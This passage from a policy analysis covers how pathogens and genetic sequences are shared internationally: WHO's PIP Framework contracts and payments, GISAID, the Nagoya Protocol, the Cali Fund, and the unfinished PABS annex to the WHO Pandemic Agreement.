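| Manufacturers of other products, such as test kits | One option | Donate test kits; reserve them at affordable prices; strengthen laboratories in developing countries; transfer technology; grant either kind of licence | 2 |
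| Universities, research institutes and others | None, but they must consider contributing | Mostly training for laboratories | 76, of which 29 include an offer |

The 10% figure is a starting point for negotiation, and a footnote allows anything from 5% to 20%. A vaccine manufacturer could in principle choose the two kinds of licence and promise no doses. The template also leaves many terms blank, including the number of antiviral courses, liability, duration and governing law, so contracts can differ considerably between companies. WHO reviews its contracts with manufacturers at least every four years and renegotiates them where circumstances have changed.

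SMTA2 has no patent clause like the one in SMTA1, so a company that signs it can still patent what it develops from a shared virus, unless its own contract forbids it. Indonesia had objected to such patents in 2007, and the Framework dealt with the objection through requests for vaccine or licences in return. Gostin and Fidler (2011), in *WHO’s Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework*, called the Framework a landmark but criticised it for avoiding the intellectual property issues that had complicated the talks.

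### How a non-binding resolution produces binding contracts

The assembly adopted the Framework under Article 23 of WHO's constitution, which allows it to make recommendations. The resolution "urges" member states to implement the Framework, and a government that withheld a virus would not legally be in breach of it.

The binding obligations arise when a virus leaves the GISRS network. The assembly can instruct WHO, which sets the membership terms for GISRS laboratories. Those laboratories hold the viruses and have agreed to release them only to recipients that sign a contract with WHO. A company that signs is bound as it would be by any other commercial contract, whatever the legal status of the resolution. If talks over a dispute fail, the two sides must go to binding arbitration.

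The final text also covers transfers to third parties, an issue negotiators had left open in 2009. Anyone who wants the virus from its original recipient must sign their own contract with WHO before receiving it. The Director-General can allow an exception, but must then ask the new recipient to sign the contract and report the case to the Framework's advisory group.

In practice the control may be looser. WHO's page on the contracts describes a notice, sent with each shipment, that the recipient must sign a contract in exchange for using the virus. If the notice comes in the same parcel as the virus, some recipients presumably have the virus before signing anything.

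The country that supplied the virus is also not a party to the contracts, so it cannot itself enforce a promise to supply vaccine. The Framework gives priority to developing countries, particularly affected ones, according to risk and need, but it does not reserve a fixed share for that country. The government of the country where the vaccine is made is not a party either, and it may be able to block exports of the doses.

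### The partnership contribution

In return, manufacturers that use GISRS are to pay WHO a yearly partnership contribution, which the Framework set at half of the network's running costs. Those costs were about $56.5 million in 2010, and half of that is about $28 million, the yearly total given in WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution*. Under the 2011 text, the payments were expected to change with the running costs, but the total has stayed at about its original level, so inflation has reduced what it buys.

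WHO finds contributors through an annual questionnaire. WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution Questionnaire 2026* (2026) defines use of the network to include receiving viruses, laboratory services, or information such as sequences and reports from the meetings that choose vaccine strains. A company that has never received a virus can therefore count as a user.

Manufacturers can also decline to pay, although most do. *Balancing Innovation and Equity* (Marsden and Mazur, 2025) gives an industry view of the scheme; Marsden works for the vaccine manufacturer Sanofi. It confirms that payment is voluntary and reports that the amounts depend on seasonal vaccine sales and can run to millions of dollars for a large company.

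WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*, published for the Framework's anniversary in 2026, reports that WHO has collected $350 million from companies. Full payment from 2012 to 2025 would have been about $392 million, so companies have paid roughly nine-tenths of what WHO asked for, which is a high rate for a voluntary scheme. Some of the gap may be late payments.

The money has supported work in 86 countries, including on laboratories, disease surveillance, drug regulation and pandemic planning. WHO also keeps part of it for responding to a pandemic and part for running the Framework. The head of Egypt's drug authority credits the scheme with helping the agency become the first in Africa to reach WHO's third level of regulatory maturity for both vaccines and medicines. Some of the benefits extend beyond influenza. Marsden and Mazur note that half of the 48 countries receiving this funding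 relied on collaborative reviews to approve COVID-19 vaccines, so each country did not have to repeat the full assessment.

### What 11% of production would provide

WHO's anniversary page also reports more than 100 signed SMTA2 contracts, so the breakdown in the table is probably slightly out of date. Through these contracts WHO has secured up to 5 million courses of antivirals, 250,000 diagnostic kits, and about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production.

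The number of doses that a percentage secures depends on total production. In *Global production capacity of seasonal and pandemic influenza vaccines in 2023*, Taaffe, Goldin and colleagues estimated from manufacturers' answers that factories could make between 4.13 and 8.26 billion doses of pandemic vaccine in 12 months. They reached the higher figure by assuming that each dose needs only as much virus material as one strain in a seasonal vaccine, and the lower figure by assuming twice as much. The first doses could be ready four to six months after production starts. Manufacturers that gave a breakdown expected fairly even output after that.

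Dividing the yearly figures by 52 gives 79 to 159 million doses a week. WHO's 11% would be 9 to 17 million a week, or 35 to 70 million in the first four weeks of supply.

About 3.8 billion people live in low-income and lower-middle-income countries, which have about 0.5% of the world's capacity to make pandemic flu vaccine. Taaffe and colleagues think each person would probably need two doses. If so, the first four weeks' supply would protect 17 to 35 million people, less than 1% of these countries' population. A full year's supply would be 450 to 910 million doses, enough for 6% to 12% of the population. Marsden and Mazur's estimate of about 700 million doses is within this range, and they also conclude that it could fall short of what these countries need.

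Even the lower estimate may be too high. It assumes that factories can switch immediately from seasonal vaccine, that the new virus grows well, and that eggs are plentiful even if bird flu is killing hens. In 2009 manufacturers made only 28% of what WHO had estimated they could, partly because demand fell. If they made 28% of the higher estimate next time, WHO's share for the whole year would be about 250 million doses.

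WHO's contracts page gives a more favorable comparison, putting the vaccine commitments at about four times the pandemic vaccine available in 2009. This makes sense if WHO means the vaccine it had available to distribute. It cannot mean world production, since four times 1.37 billion doses would be well over half of even the higher capacity estimate.

The commitments would mainly let poorer countries start vaccinating some health workers when deliveries to rich countries began, instead of months later. They would not come close to ending a shortage. Somebody would still have to pay for part of the supply, because the 11% includes doses that manufacturers have agreed to sell to WHO at affordable prices rather than donate.

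### Commitments that no pandemic has tested

The contracts have never been triggered, because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2009 and COVID-19 was caused by a coronavirus, so nobody knows whether the vaccine would arrive. About 80% of pandemic flu vaccine capacity is in high-income countries, whose governments would be under great pressure to keep the vaccine. Marsden and Mazur count 104 countries that banned or limited exports of vaccines or their raw materials during COVID-19. The European Union allowed vaccine exports only if they did not threaten its own advance purchases, and India restricted its vaccine exports when cases surged at home.

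Rich countries have again signed advance contracts for pandemic flu vaccine. Airfinity's *Is the world ready for a bird flu pandemic?* counts contracts for more than 800 million doses for the European Union and Germany, whose combined population is around 450 million. WHO's claim on a share of vaccine as it is produced should let it receive doses at the same time as these buyers. But governments can block manufacturers from exporting vaccine, and, as Gostin and Fidler pointed out in 2011, rich states did not promise to donate any of the vaccine they buy.

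Marsden and Mazur want governments to commit to exports in advance and to run drills with manufacturers. An industry author has an interest in presenting this as a problem for governments, but the record from COVID-19 supports the point. Discovering the obstacles in a drill would also do less harm than discovering them during a pandemic.

Pandemic influenza remains a threat. H5N1 has recently reached birds in Australia and New Zealand, according to WHO's *Asia-Pacific regional influenza network sharpens focus on avian influenza preparedness* (2026).

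### Seasonal viruses and companies that need only a sequence

The Framework excludes seasonal flu viruses, which are most of the viruses the network handles. This exclusion is scientifically awkward because a pandemic virus may develop from a mutated seasonal one, and manufacturers would use the same factories for both vaccines, as Infection Control Today explains. A company can build a large seasonal vaccine business on viruses from GISRS without signing SMTA2. The partnership contribution partly makes up for this, since WHO counts seasonal services as use of the network and charges companies according to their seasonal sales.

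Sequence data is a more serious gap. The Framework's definition of biological materials covers clinical samples, viruses, RNA extracted from them and DNA copies of whole viral genes, but not sequences stored as computer files. The negotiators agreed that laboratories in the network should share sequences quickly with each other and with the originating laboratory, and left other questions about sequence data for later discussion.

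Taaffe and colleagues explain that manufacturers need only genetic information to start making recombinant vaccines, which use a viral protein produced in insect cells. A company can have the purified protein in 38 days. If it takes the sequence from a database and never receives material from the network, it has no duty to sign SMTA2 or promise any vaccine. WHO might ask it to contribute as a user of sequence information, but payment is voluntary.

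For now this gap is small. About 84% of pandemic vaccine capacity uses eggs, and those manufacturers need a physical virus. Companies that use sequences may also want live virus to test their products, which would bring them back to the network. But most vaccines in clinical development against H5 and H7 bird flu already use egg-free methods, and mRNA vaccines, which also start from a sequence, could be faster still. As these methods spread, fewer companies will need the virus samples that they must sign an agreement to receive.

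In 2019 the assembly closed a narrower loophole. The second edition of WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework* clarifies that some indirect uses of the biological materials also require an SMTA2. The rule still doesn't cover a company that works only from a sequence, because the company uses no materials.

### Defenders, critics and official reviews

Huvos, who heads the Framework's secretariat at WHO, calls it "the world's first and only functioning" global system of access and benefit-sharing for public health. Farida Al Hosani, who runs a disease elimination institute, gives the best reply to the complaint that no pandemic has tested it. She praises the scheme because "it doesn't wait for the pandemic to unlock its resources". This is a good defence of the partnership contribution, which has paid for laboratories and training that countries use every year, but not of the vaccine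 commitments, which provide nothing until a pandemic starts. Huvos also concedes that the funds are limited and can only supplement other sources.

Kamradt-Scott and Lee (2011), in *The 2011 Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework*, judged the agreement to be a diplomatic stand-off rather than reform, one that hid disagreements about WHO's authority over governments and the role of private companies without resolving them. WHO secured its contracts only after they wrote, and the more than 100 signatures suggest that the Framework was more than diplomacy. But they were right that the question of authority remained open, since the Framework, like the 2007 resolution, avoids ruling on whether a country must share a virus.

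Official reviews have looked at parts of the system. An independent committee reported in 2011 on the response to the 2009 pandemic, as the Framework was going to the assembly. It found the world "ill-prepared to respond to a severe influenza pandemic", according to Infection Control Today's *Review Committee Supports WHO's Pandemic Response*. The Framework required a review of its text by 2016. In 2021 outside reviewers assessed the plan for spending the partnership contribution, and WHO changed its indicators and milestones as a result.

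Manufacturers still find the results hard to judge. Marsden and Mazur complain that WHO's reports don't make clear how much better prepared countries are, that some money has gone to subjects beyond influenza, and that WHO gives too little weight to companies' comments on its plans. They write that the private sector does not consider the model fit for purpose, and they think it is risky to base the new Pandemic Agreement's pathogen-sharing system on it. Companies that pay for a scheme are likely to want more control over it, but their discontent matters here because half of the bargain depends on payments they are free to stop.

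## Sharing genetic sequences: GISAID, the Nagoya Protocol and the Cali Fund

China reported the first human infections with H7N9 bird flu on 31 March 2013, and its scientists posted the virus's sequences on GISAID, an online database, the same day. American laboratories began building a vaccine candidate from the sequences within days, although the first virus sample did not reach the CDC until around 11 April. In 2007 Indonesia had been able to delay foreign work on its newest viruses by withholding samples, but by 2013 a government that wanted to do the same would have had to withhold the sequences too.

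In January 2020, Chinese scientists published the genome of the coronavirus that causes COVID-19. The American company Moderna designed its vaccine from the sequence within days, without waiting for a sample of the virus.

A company that works from a sequence file can also avoid conditions attached to the sample, such as those in WHO's SMTA2 contract. Hammond, who had earlier counted the H5N1 patent applications, described such a case in 2019. The American company Regeneron had taken a sequence from a Guinean patient's virus from a public database and used it to develop an Ebola treatment. A German laboratory held the virus and would have asked a commercial user to agree to benefit-sharing terms.

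### Open databases and registered users

Most published sequences are in three linked archives: GenBank in the United States, the European Nucleotide Archive in the United Kingdom and the DNA Data Bank of Japan. Strobeyko's *When science meets sovereignty* explains that anyone may search them anonymously and that records may not carry a licence or other restriction. This policy came out of human genome research, whose leaders agreed in Bermuda in 1996 to release sequences within 24 hours of producing them. Journals now generally require authors to deposit their sequences in one of the archives before publication.

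Neither the archive nor the country that supplied a sequence knows what a user does with it. Copies also spread automatically from one database to another. Strobeyko cites a study of 743 databases of non-human pathogen sequences, which found that 705 linked to or downloaded from the three archives. The study concluded that tracking every sequence was technically infeasible because users can easily copy and modify the files. In 2023 the archives began requiring submitters to state where and when they had collected the original sample. This helps show which country a sequence came from, but not who has used it.

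GISAID, by contrast, attaches conditions to the data it shares. Its founders launched it at the World Health Assembly in May 2008, during the dispute over H5N1, and Indonesia began sending its sequences to the new database that month. Users must register with their names and affiliations, which other users can see, and accept a database access agreement. The agreement lets them work with the data, but they must credit the laboratories that supplied the sequences, collaborate with them, and not pass the data to anyone outside GISAID. GISAID can suspend or close the accounts of users who break these terms.

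These rules address Indonesia's complaint about the conduct of foreign scientists, but not its complaint about vaccines. A GISAID user who develops a product must credit and collaborate with the provider, but does not have to give the provider doses or money.

Even so, the rules seem to have encouraged sharing. According to Strobeyko, many laboratories in low- and middle-income countries have preferred GISAID, and during the COVID-19 pandemic it held the world's largest collection of coronavirus genomes. Nobody can know how many of those laboratories would have used GenBank if GISAID had not existed. But GISAID grew that large despite being less convenient to use, and scientists who fear that a better-equipped team will publish their findings first have an obvious reason to want the agreement.

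The main drawback of GISAID is that users cannot repost its data. Researchers cannot publish the sequences alongside their analysis, so readers who want to check it need their own accounts. It is also harder to combine GISAID data with data from the open archives. In early 2021, hundreds of scientists called for researchers to post coronavirus genomes in the open archives. Others, many of them in poorer countries, replied that they would lose credit for their work.

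### GISAID's power to exclude users

In March 2023 GISAID suspended the accounts of several scientists in a dispute over the origin of COVID-19. They had downloaded sequences that Chinese researchers had posted from swabs at the Huanan market in Wuhan, and had presented an analysis of them to WHO. GISAID accused them of breaking its terms by preparing to publish before the researchers who had supplied the data. The scientists replied that they had offered to collaborate. The sequences had meanwhile been removed from the database at the Chinese researchers' request.

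GISAID's rule against scooping is meant for roughly this kind of case, so the suspension was not obviously an abuse. But the data were more than three years old and relevant to a question of worldwide importance, and GISAID alone decided whether the scientists had collaborated enough.

A month later the journal Science published an investigation of GISAID and its founder, Peter Bogner. Strobeyko summarises the reports about Bogner, including that he used multiple personas and treated researchers and their submissions arbitrarily. Laboratories around the world had come to depend on a private foundation that could lock them out, and many were unsure who made its decisions.

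Any organisation that vetted users of powerful AI models would have the same power, and the people it turned away would want reasons and a way to appeal. GISAID has less control than a developer who offers hosted access, because closing an account prevents new downloads but does not remove files from the user's computer. Its agreement is therefore more like a licence attached to downloadable model weights.

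### The Nagoya Protocol

The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted the Nagoya Protocol in 2010 to put the convention's rules on access and benefit-sharing into practice. It took effect in October 2014 and had 142 parties by 2025. It keeps the convention's requirements of prior informed consent and mutually agreed terms, and its annex suggests terms such as access fees, royalties, joint ownership of patents, or training. It also requires parties to check on users of genetic material within their own borders. Without these checks, a provider country would have little recourse once the material had gone abroad.

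Negotiating separately for every sample can be slow. Strobeyko quotes an earlier finding that some users in the European Union reported that a negotiation could cost €500 to €10,000, take up to 500 hours of staff time, and last as long as three years. These figures are not specific to pathogens, and the highest are presumably extreme cases. But a delay of only a few months could mean that a flu virus sample arrives too late for the WHO meeting on vaccine strains.

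The protocol's negotiators anticipated part of this problem. Under Article 8(b), governments writing their access laws must "pay due regard" to present or imminent emergencies that threaten human, animal or plant health. They may also consider the need for fast access to the material and fast sharing of the benefits, including affordable treatments for people who need them. Indonesia had asked for roughly this combination. However, the article does not require a government to waive consent or set a deadline for deciding. It also does little for routine surveillance, because laboratories need ordinary seasonal viruses every month, whether or not there is an emergency.

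Under Article 4, the protocol does not apply where a specialised international agreement on access and benefit-sharing does, provided that agreement is consistent with the aims of the protocol and the convention. Governments could therefore replace thousands of separate negotiations with one set of rules for a particular group of pathogens.

### Why consent works badly for files

Strobeyko reads the convention and the protocol as covering only physical samples, which leaves sequences outside both. Many governments have filled the gap with their own laws. A report by the law firm Covington & Burling for the pharmaceutical industry found at least 100 access laws worldwide, including 39 that applied or probably applied to pathogen sequences. An academic review found 104 enforceable policies but only 22 countries with a codified position on pathogen sequences. The academic count is safer because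 the industry figure includes laws that only probably applied to sequences.

Some of these laws require the same consent and negotiated terms for sequence data as for a physical sample. But a researcher with a new virus may compare its sequence with thousands of records from dozens of countries and use only a few of them. Asking every government beforehand would be impractical, and it is not clear which of them should share in the benefits of a product that draws a little on each. If one country's terms are too demanding, a company can often find a similar sequence from another. A country that tightens its rules after posting a sequence also can't recover the copies people have already downloaded.

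Strobeyko therefore proposes leaving access open and imposing duties later, when a user publishes, patents or sells something. Imposing duties at that stage would suit the technology much better, since publications, patents and products are visible, unlike downloads. Physical samples would still come with binding contracts.

Provider countries have a serious objection, however. Indonesia obtained concessions because it could withhold samples, whereas a country that posts its sequences must trust others to collect the money and pass it on. The CBD Alliance, a network of campaign groups, made a similar point in its *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (Forest & Finance, 2026), which warned against a system that digitises and commercialises the South's genetic resources without prior informed consent or fair benefit-sharing. The biodiversity convention's new fund is the first large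 test of whether companies will pay for sequences they can already use for free.

### Who should pay into the Cali Fund

Governments created the fund at the convention's 2024 conference in Cali, Colombia. They adopted the decision, with late amendments from India, on the morning after the conference's official last day. Ramakrishnan (2024) writes in *COP16 adopts initial modalities for DSI multilateral mechanism with last-minute amendments* that these amendments helped developing countries preserve their sovereign rights over genetic resources.

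The Convention on Biological Diversity's decision, *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), calls for payments from companies that benefit directly or indirectly from sequence data. The sectors it lists as likely to benefit include pharmaceuticals, cosmetics, plant and animal breeding, biotechnology, and sequence-related services such as artificial intelligence. Universities and public databases do not have to pay, and neither do companies in the listed sectors that don't use sequences.

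The decision applies to companies that exceed at least two of three thresholds, averaged over three years: $20 million in total assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. They should contribute 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue each year. A young biotechnology company with plenty of investors' money but no sales would exceed only the first threshold, so it would not be expected to contribute.

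A vaccine manufacturer with assets of $800 million, yearly sales of $500 million and a profit of $100 million would exceed all three thresholds. It would contribute $1 million if it paid on profit, or $500,000 if it paid on revenue. The decision does not specify who chooses the method. A company free to choose would pay the smaller amount, which is the one based on revenue when profit is more than 10% of sales and the one based on profit when it is less.

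The calculation uses the whole company's results, however little of its business depends on sequences. If the manufacturer sold only $10 million of products developed with sequence data, a $500,000 contribution would equal 5% of those sales. A levy on individual products would avoid this, but somebody would have to establish which products had used which sequences. Using company-wide results is simpler and avoids arguments between companies and governments over this, but a company with one such product has good reason to complain.

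A company that pays receives a certificate stating that it has met its obligations under the mechanism for the year, but the certificate does not clearly protect it from national laws. The Cali decision invites governments to avoid charging twice for the same use, but they keep the right to make their own access rules. In February 2025 the Nagoya Protocol's parties took note of the decision in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2025), but did not say how the new fund would relate to the protocol.

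### What companies have paid

The Cali Fund opened in February 2025. By 20 October 2026 it had received $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). The British company Prozomix had paid $5,000, the Belgian company E-BIOM $1,085, and the British company TierraViva AI $1,000. Two other companies had pledged a further $3,571.

A document prepared for the fund had mentioned that it might raise $1 billion a year. At 0.1% of revenue, that would require contributions from companies with combined revenue of $1 trillion. At the suggested rates, Prozomix's payment corresponds to $5 million in revenue or $500,000 in profit, both far below the thresholds. Unless the company paid less than those rates, it was probably too small to be expected to contribute under the decision.

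The Cali Fund is weak because payment is voluntary and companies face no consequences for not paying. Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI told AFP that a company may well ask why it should contribute when its competitors do not. A policy adviser at Plant-for-the-Planet, a conservation group, said that no country had passed a law to encourage contributions or was discussing one. The pharmaceutical industry's federation objected that the scheme overlaps with existing law and rests on mistaken assumptions about how companies use sequences to discover medicines.

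Payments under the PIP Framework are voluntary too, yet flu manufacturers have paid about nine-tenths of what WHO asked for. Those companies are few and easy to identify, and they rely on WHO's laboratories every season for viruses and strain recommendations. The Cali Fund asks a much larger and more varied group of companies to pay for databases that they can search anonymously and could still use if they refused. That difference probably explains the gap in payments better than the contribution rates do, and it would matter for any attempt to collect money from users of open-weight AI models. Landry cautions that the small sum received so far doesn't show whether the fund will succeed, since governments could still pass laws that encourage or require companies to contribute.

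### The Yerevan conference of October 2026

The Cali decision left the permanent thresholds, contribution rates and formula for distributing the money to the convention's next conference, which ended in Yerevan, Armenia, on 31 October 2026. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries approved all the major negotiating texts, unlike in Cali, where the talks ran so late that too few delegations were left to continue. The Convention on Biological Diversity secretariat's press release, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), announced nearly $2 billion in new biodiversity funding from other sources but did not mention the Cali Fund.

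The conference's president had proposed postponing most of the difficult choices on sequence data. The president's draft, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, reaffirmed 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue as indicative rates instead of fixing them. It sent the study on rates to another committee and set up a working group to report to the next conference, in Ecuador in 2028. Governments and companies would submit views on charging by product and on what "direct and indirect use" of a sequence means. The final wording may differ, but it could not have made the voluntary fund compulsory, because the conference's decisions do not bind governments.

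In the meantime, the draft allowed the fund's steering committee to issue companies transitional certificates each year, while it continued to work out their legal effect. The committee could also begin distributing money before governments had agreed on a formula, but only if the fund reached $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had received by 20 October.

The draft's interim formula would give half of the money to indigenous peoples and local communities, and half to developing countries and countries with economies in transition. Of the countries' half, 70% would be allocated by an index of biodiversity, 20% in equal shares and 10% according to national income. None of the money would depend on how many sequences a country had supplied. The Cali decision had listed the origin of sequences as a possible criterion but noted that the records were often incomplete.

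A country that posted the sequence of a dangerous new flu virus would therefore earn nothing extra, and any money it did receive would mainly be for conservation, which makes the fund a poor substitute for a promise of vaccines. The Convention on Biological Diversity decision also excludes sequences if another international agreement covers how their benefits are shared, as the planned WHO system would for pandemic pathogens.

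### Which delays have happened

Drug companies and many scientists say that access laws slow the response to outbreaks. The best evidence comes from seasonal influenza. WHO has reported to its member states that national access laws, or uncertainty about what they required, delayed some shipments of seasonal flu viruses. The PIP Framework does not prevent such delays, because it excludes seasonal viruses. There is much less evidence that the delays made a vaccine worse. To show that, somebody would have to identify a virus that arrived late, establish that WHO would otherwise have recommended it for the vaccine, and demonstrate that it matched the following season's infections better than the virus WHO chose.

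Brazil's slow release of Zika samples in 2016 is also well documented. A new law on genetic resources had taken effect in November 2015, but the government did not issue the detailed rules until the following May, when the epidemic was well under way. Brazilian scientists did not know how to send samples abroad legally, and foreign laboratories worked with older strains from other countries. The delay resulted more from a failure to prepare for an emergency than from a decision to refuse access. An exemption of the kind Article 8(b) encourages could have prevented much of the delay if Brazil had written it before the outbreak.

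No access law caused the dispute over the MERS virus, though it is often cited alongside these cases. In June 2012 a doctor in Jeddah sent a patient's sample to Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, where scientists identified a new coronavirus. Erasmus applied for a patent and supplied the virus to other laboratories under a contract. Saudi Arabia's deputy health minister complained that the sample had left the country without permission and that the contract had delayed the development of tests. Erasmus denied this and said it had sent the virus free of charge to dozens of laboratories. Researchers had published a test by the end of September 2012, days after the discovery became public, so a serious delay in testing is hard to believe. The complaint about permission was stronger, and it concerned too little control over samples rather than too much.

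During the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, foreign laboratories took thousands of blood samples out of West Africa. Scientists and officials in the affected countries later complained that they did not know where many of them were and could not use them for their own research. Access laws had done little to stop the exports, and the countries had few ways to claim a share of whatever came from the samples.

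Governments can also withhold samples for reasons unrelated to access laws, and repealing those laws would not prevent this. In August 2018 the New York Times reported that China had refused for more than a year to send the United States samples of newer H7N9 viruses, although it had quickly posted H7N9 sequences in 2013.

The harm from national controls on sharing sequences is still mostly a prediction. Strobeyko, who is critical of these controls, writes that they risk high costs and could "potentially" impede sharing in an emergency. The concern is reasonable, since a scientist who is unsure whether posting a sequence is legal may wait for advice, and a week's delay can matter a great deal early in an outbreak. But the documented delays in influenza and Zika involved physical samples, and counting the laws that might apply to sequences does not show how often anyone has withheld a sequence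 because of them.

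## The unfinished pathogen-sharing annex to the Pandemic Agreement

The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Governments had negotiated it in response to COVID-19, when poorer countries waited longest for vaccines. Article 12 establishes a Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system but leaves the detailed rules to an annex, which governments are still negotiating. The system would apply the basic bargain of the PIP Framework to other pathogens that could cause a pandemic. It would also include sequence data, which the PIP Framework's contracts do not cover.

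### What Article 12 promises

Under Article 12 ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025), countries share samples and sequences rapidly and, "on an equal footing", users share the benefits, such as vaccines, treatments, tests and yearly payments. All parts of the system must start at the same time, so countries would not have to send samples for years while manufacturers were still discussing what they owed. The annex must also address both traceability and open access to data. These aims conflict, and much of the argument since 2025 has been about how to meet both.

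The most specific promise applies in a "pandemic emergency", the highest alert level under the International Health Regulations. Each participating manufacturer would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20% of its real-time production of vaccines, treatments and tests for the pathogen. It would have to donate at least 10% of its production and reserve the rest of WHO's share for WHO to buy at affordable prices.

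Suppose a participating manufacturer makes 100 million doses over ten months. WHO's target share is 20 million doses. At least 10 million of them are free, and WHO can buy the rest at an affordable price. If production is steady, WHO can get two million doses a month from the start, while the manufacturer sells the other eight million to any buyer. At two doses per person, WHO's share would protect 10 million people.

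Article 12 allows flexibility on the reserved doses, depending on the manufacturer, so the only firm minimum within the target is the 10 million donated doses. This is still stricter than the PIP Framework, which lets a vaccine manufacturer offer licences instead of doses.

The number of participating manufacturers matters as much as the percentage. Article 12 leaves the definition of "participating manufacturer" to the annex. If a second company also makes 100 million doses but never signs a contract, WHO's target is still 20 million doses, but that is only 10% of the total supply.

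Article 12 is vaguer about public health emergencies of international concern, the next level down, for which the annex needs to include only "options" for access to products. The annex's other benefits include training, research cooperation and licences for manufacturers in developing countries.

### Why no country can sign yet

Under Article 31, the Agreement opens for signature only after the assembly adopts the annex. The Agreement then takes effect 30 days after the sixtieth ratification, so even an annex adopted in May 2027 would not apply immediately. Morich, Strobeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Pandemics Snapshot*, call this arrangement "an uncommon feature in international law".

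There are good reasons to finish the annex before governments ratify the Agreement. The assembly adopted the Agreement under Article 19 of WHO's constitution, which provides for international conventions and requires a two-thirds majority, as Buder explains in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026). The PIP Framework was only a recommendation, but the Agreement, including its annex, will legally bind the governments that ratify it. A government that ratified now would be accepting a pathogen-sharing system without knowing its terms. Developing countries would also lose bargaining power if richer countries could bring the Agreement's duties on disease surveillance into force first.

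The dispute over pathogens also delays the rest of the Agreement, including its provisions on technology transfer and a global supply network. In the resolution adopting the Agreement (WHO, 2025), member states urged one another to follow it voluntarily if a pandemic emergency came before it took effect. Poorer countries have little reason to rely on that, since voluntary commitments disappointed them during COVID-19.

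### Sixteen months of talks

The assembly told a working group, open to all member states, to start work by 15 July 2025 and deliver the annex by May 2026. Its first co-chairs were Tovar da Silva Nunes of Brazil and Matthew Harpur of the United Kingdom. Many developing countries negotiate in blocs, partly because they have few negotiators. Lia Tadesse, a former Ethiopian health minister, recalled that some countries sent 20 to 25 experts to the earlier talks on the Agreement, while African countries might have one or two (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026).

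Two blocs, the Africa Group and the cross-regional Group for Equity, together include more than 80 countries with about three-quarters of the world's population. In December 2025 they presented draft standard contracts for samples and sequences. In March 2026 the officers who run the talks circulated a new draft of the annex. The Third World Network's article *Bureau PABS Text Only Accommodates EU's Unreasonable Demands* (2026) accused the officers of siding with the European Union, called the draft weak on benefit-sharing, and said that it "effectively normalises biopiracy".

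The working group's last session before the deadline ended on 1 May without agreement. WHO (2026) announced that governments needed more time, and the assembly gave them until May 2027, with the option of a special session in 2026. *WHA79* (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026) blames the delay mainly on developed countries' reluctance to accept binding contracts at the moment of access. Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan write for the Third World Network, which has taken a side in the dispute, but the timing of contracts was one of the main unresolved issues.

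Negotiators summarised their positions in *Pre-IGWG7 informals outcomes* (2026), dated 6 July. They agreed that benefit-sharing duties should come from PABS contracts, and that recipients outside WHO's laboratory network should accept a shipment agreement before a sample is sent to them. They disagreed on whether the shipment agreement should itself contain benefit-sharing duties and whether users of sequence data must register. Some worried that organisations would describe themselves as non-commercial while earning money from the material.

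The meaning of "legally binding" was not fully settled either. WHO's secretariat noted that it might mean consequences under WHO's own rules rather than a duty that a national court could enforce. The prospect of losing WHO status might worry a laboratory, but it would hardly matter to a vaccine company that had no such status.

In September the group discussed which pathogens the system would cover. In *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, Ramakrishnan (2026) reports growing agreement on combining a regularly updated list with criteria for new pathogens. Some developed countries wanted access to pathogens that might cause an international emergency short of a pandemic, but would not commit to sharing products during such an emergency. A delegate from a developing country replied that if countries had to share pathogens at that stage, companies should have to share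 benefits too.

The ninth session ran from 2 to 13 November 2026. At its opening, Indonesia spoke for the Group for Equity and said that no country wanted its response to a pandemic "to depend on charity", as Cullinan reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026). Indonesia had sought much the same guarantee when it first withheld its flu samples nearly twenty years earlier. At the end of the session, Da Silva Nunes reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026), though a chair has reason to sound hopeful. Governments still had no agreed annex, but they recommitted to finishing it for the assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

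### The Federated Model and the Hybrid Model

In July 2026 the Africa Group proposed a Federated Model and the European Union proposed a Hybrid Model. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the two in the "Geneva Telegram" series of the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. Both models include a laboratory network coordinated by WHO, existing databases that WHO would recognise, and binding PABS contracts. They differ on where samples and data should be held, on what terms countries may share them, and when users start to owe something in return.

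Shashikant and Ramakrishnan's *Working group considers conceptual design of PABS system* (2026) gives the fullest public account of how each proposal would work. They write for the Third World Network and strongly oppose the Hybrid Model, so their description of it is less reliable than their description of the African plan. Their description of the Hybrid Model does agree with Cullinan's *Pandemic Talks* (2026) on the main points.

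| | Federated Model (Africa Group) | Hybrid Model (European Union) |
|---|---|---|
| Control of data | Countries keep sequences in databases of their choice, ideally national ones. Users cannot download raw sequences unless the provider allows it. | Countries use databases that WHO recognises, including some that allow anonymous access. They may also share outside the system. |
| Registration | Every user registers once with a central hub. | Some databases require it. Others only ask users to click to accept terms. |
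| Contracts | Recipients accept a standard contract before a sample leaves. Manufacturers also sign a data agreement and a benefit-sharing contract with WHO. | Every recipient of a sample accepts a shipping agreement. Whether it must also sign a benefit-sharing contract depends on the pathway. |
| Identifiers | A permanent identifier links each sample and sequence to its origin. | By September, negotiators were converging on identifiers for both samples and sequences. |
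| When duties begin | Before access | Before access, later or not at all, depending on the pathway |

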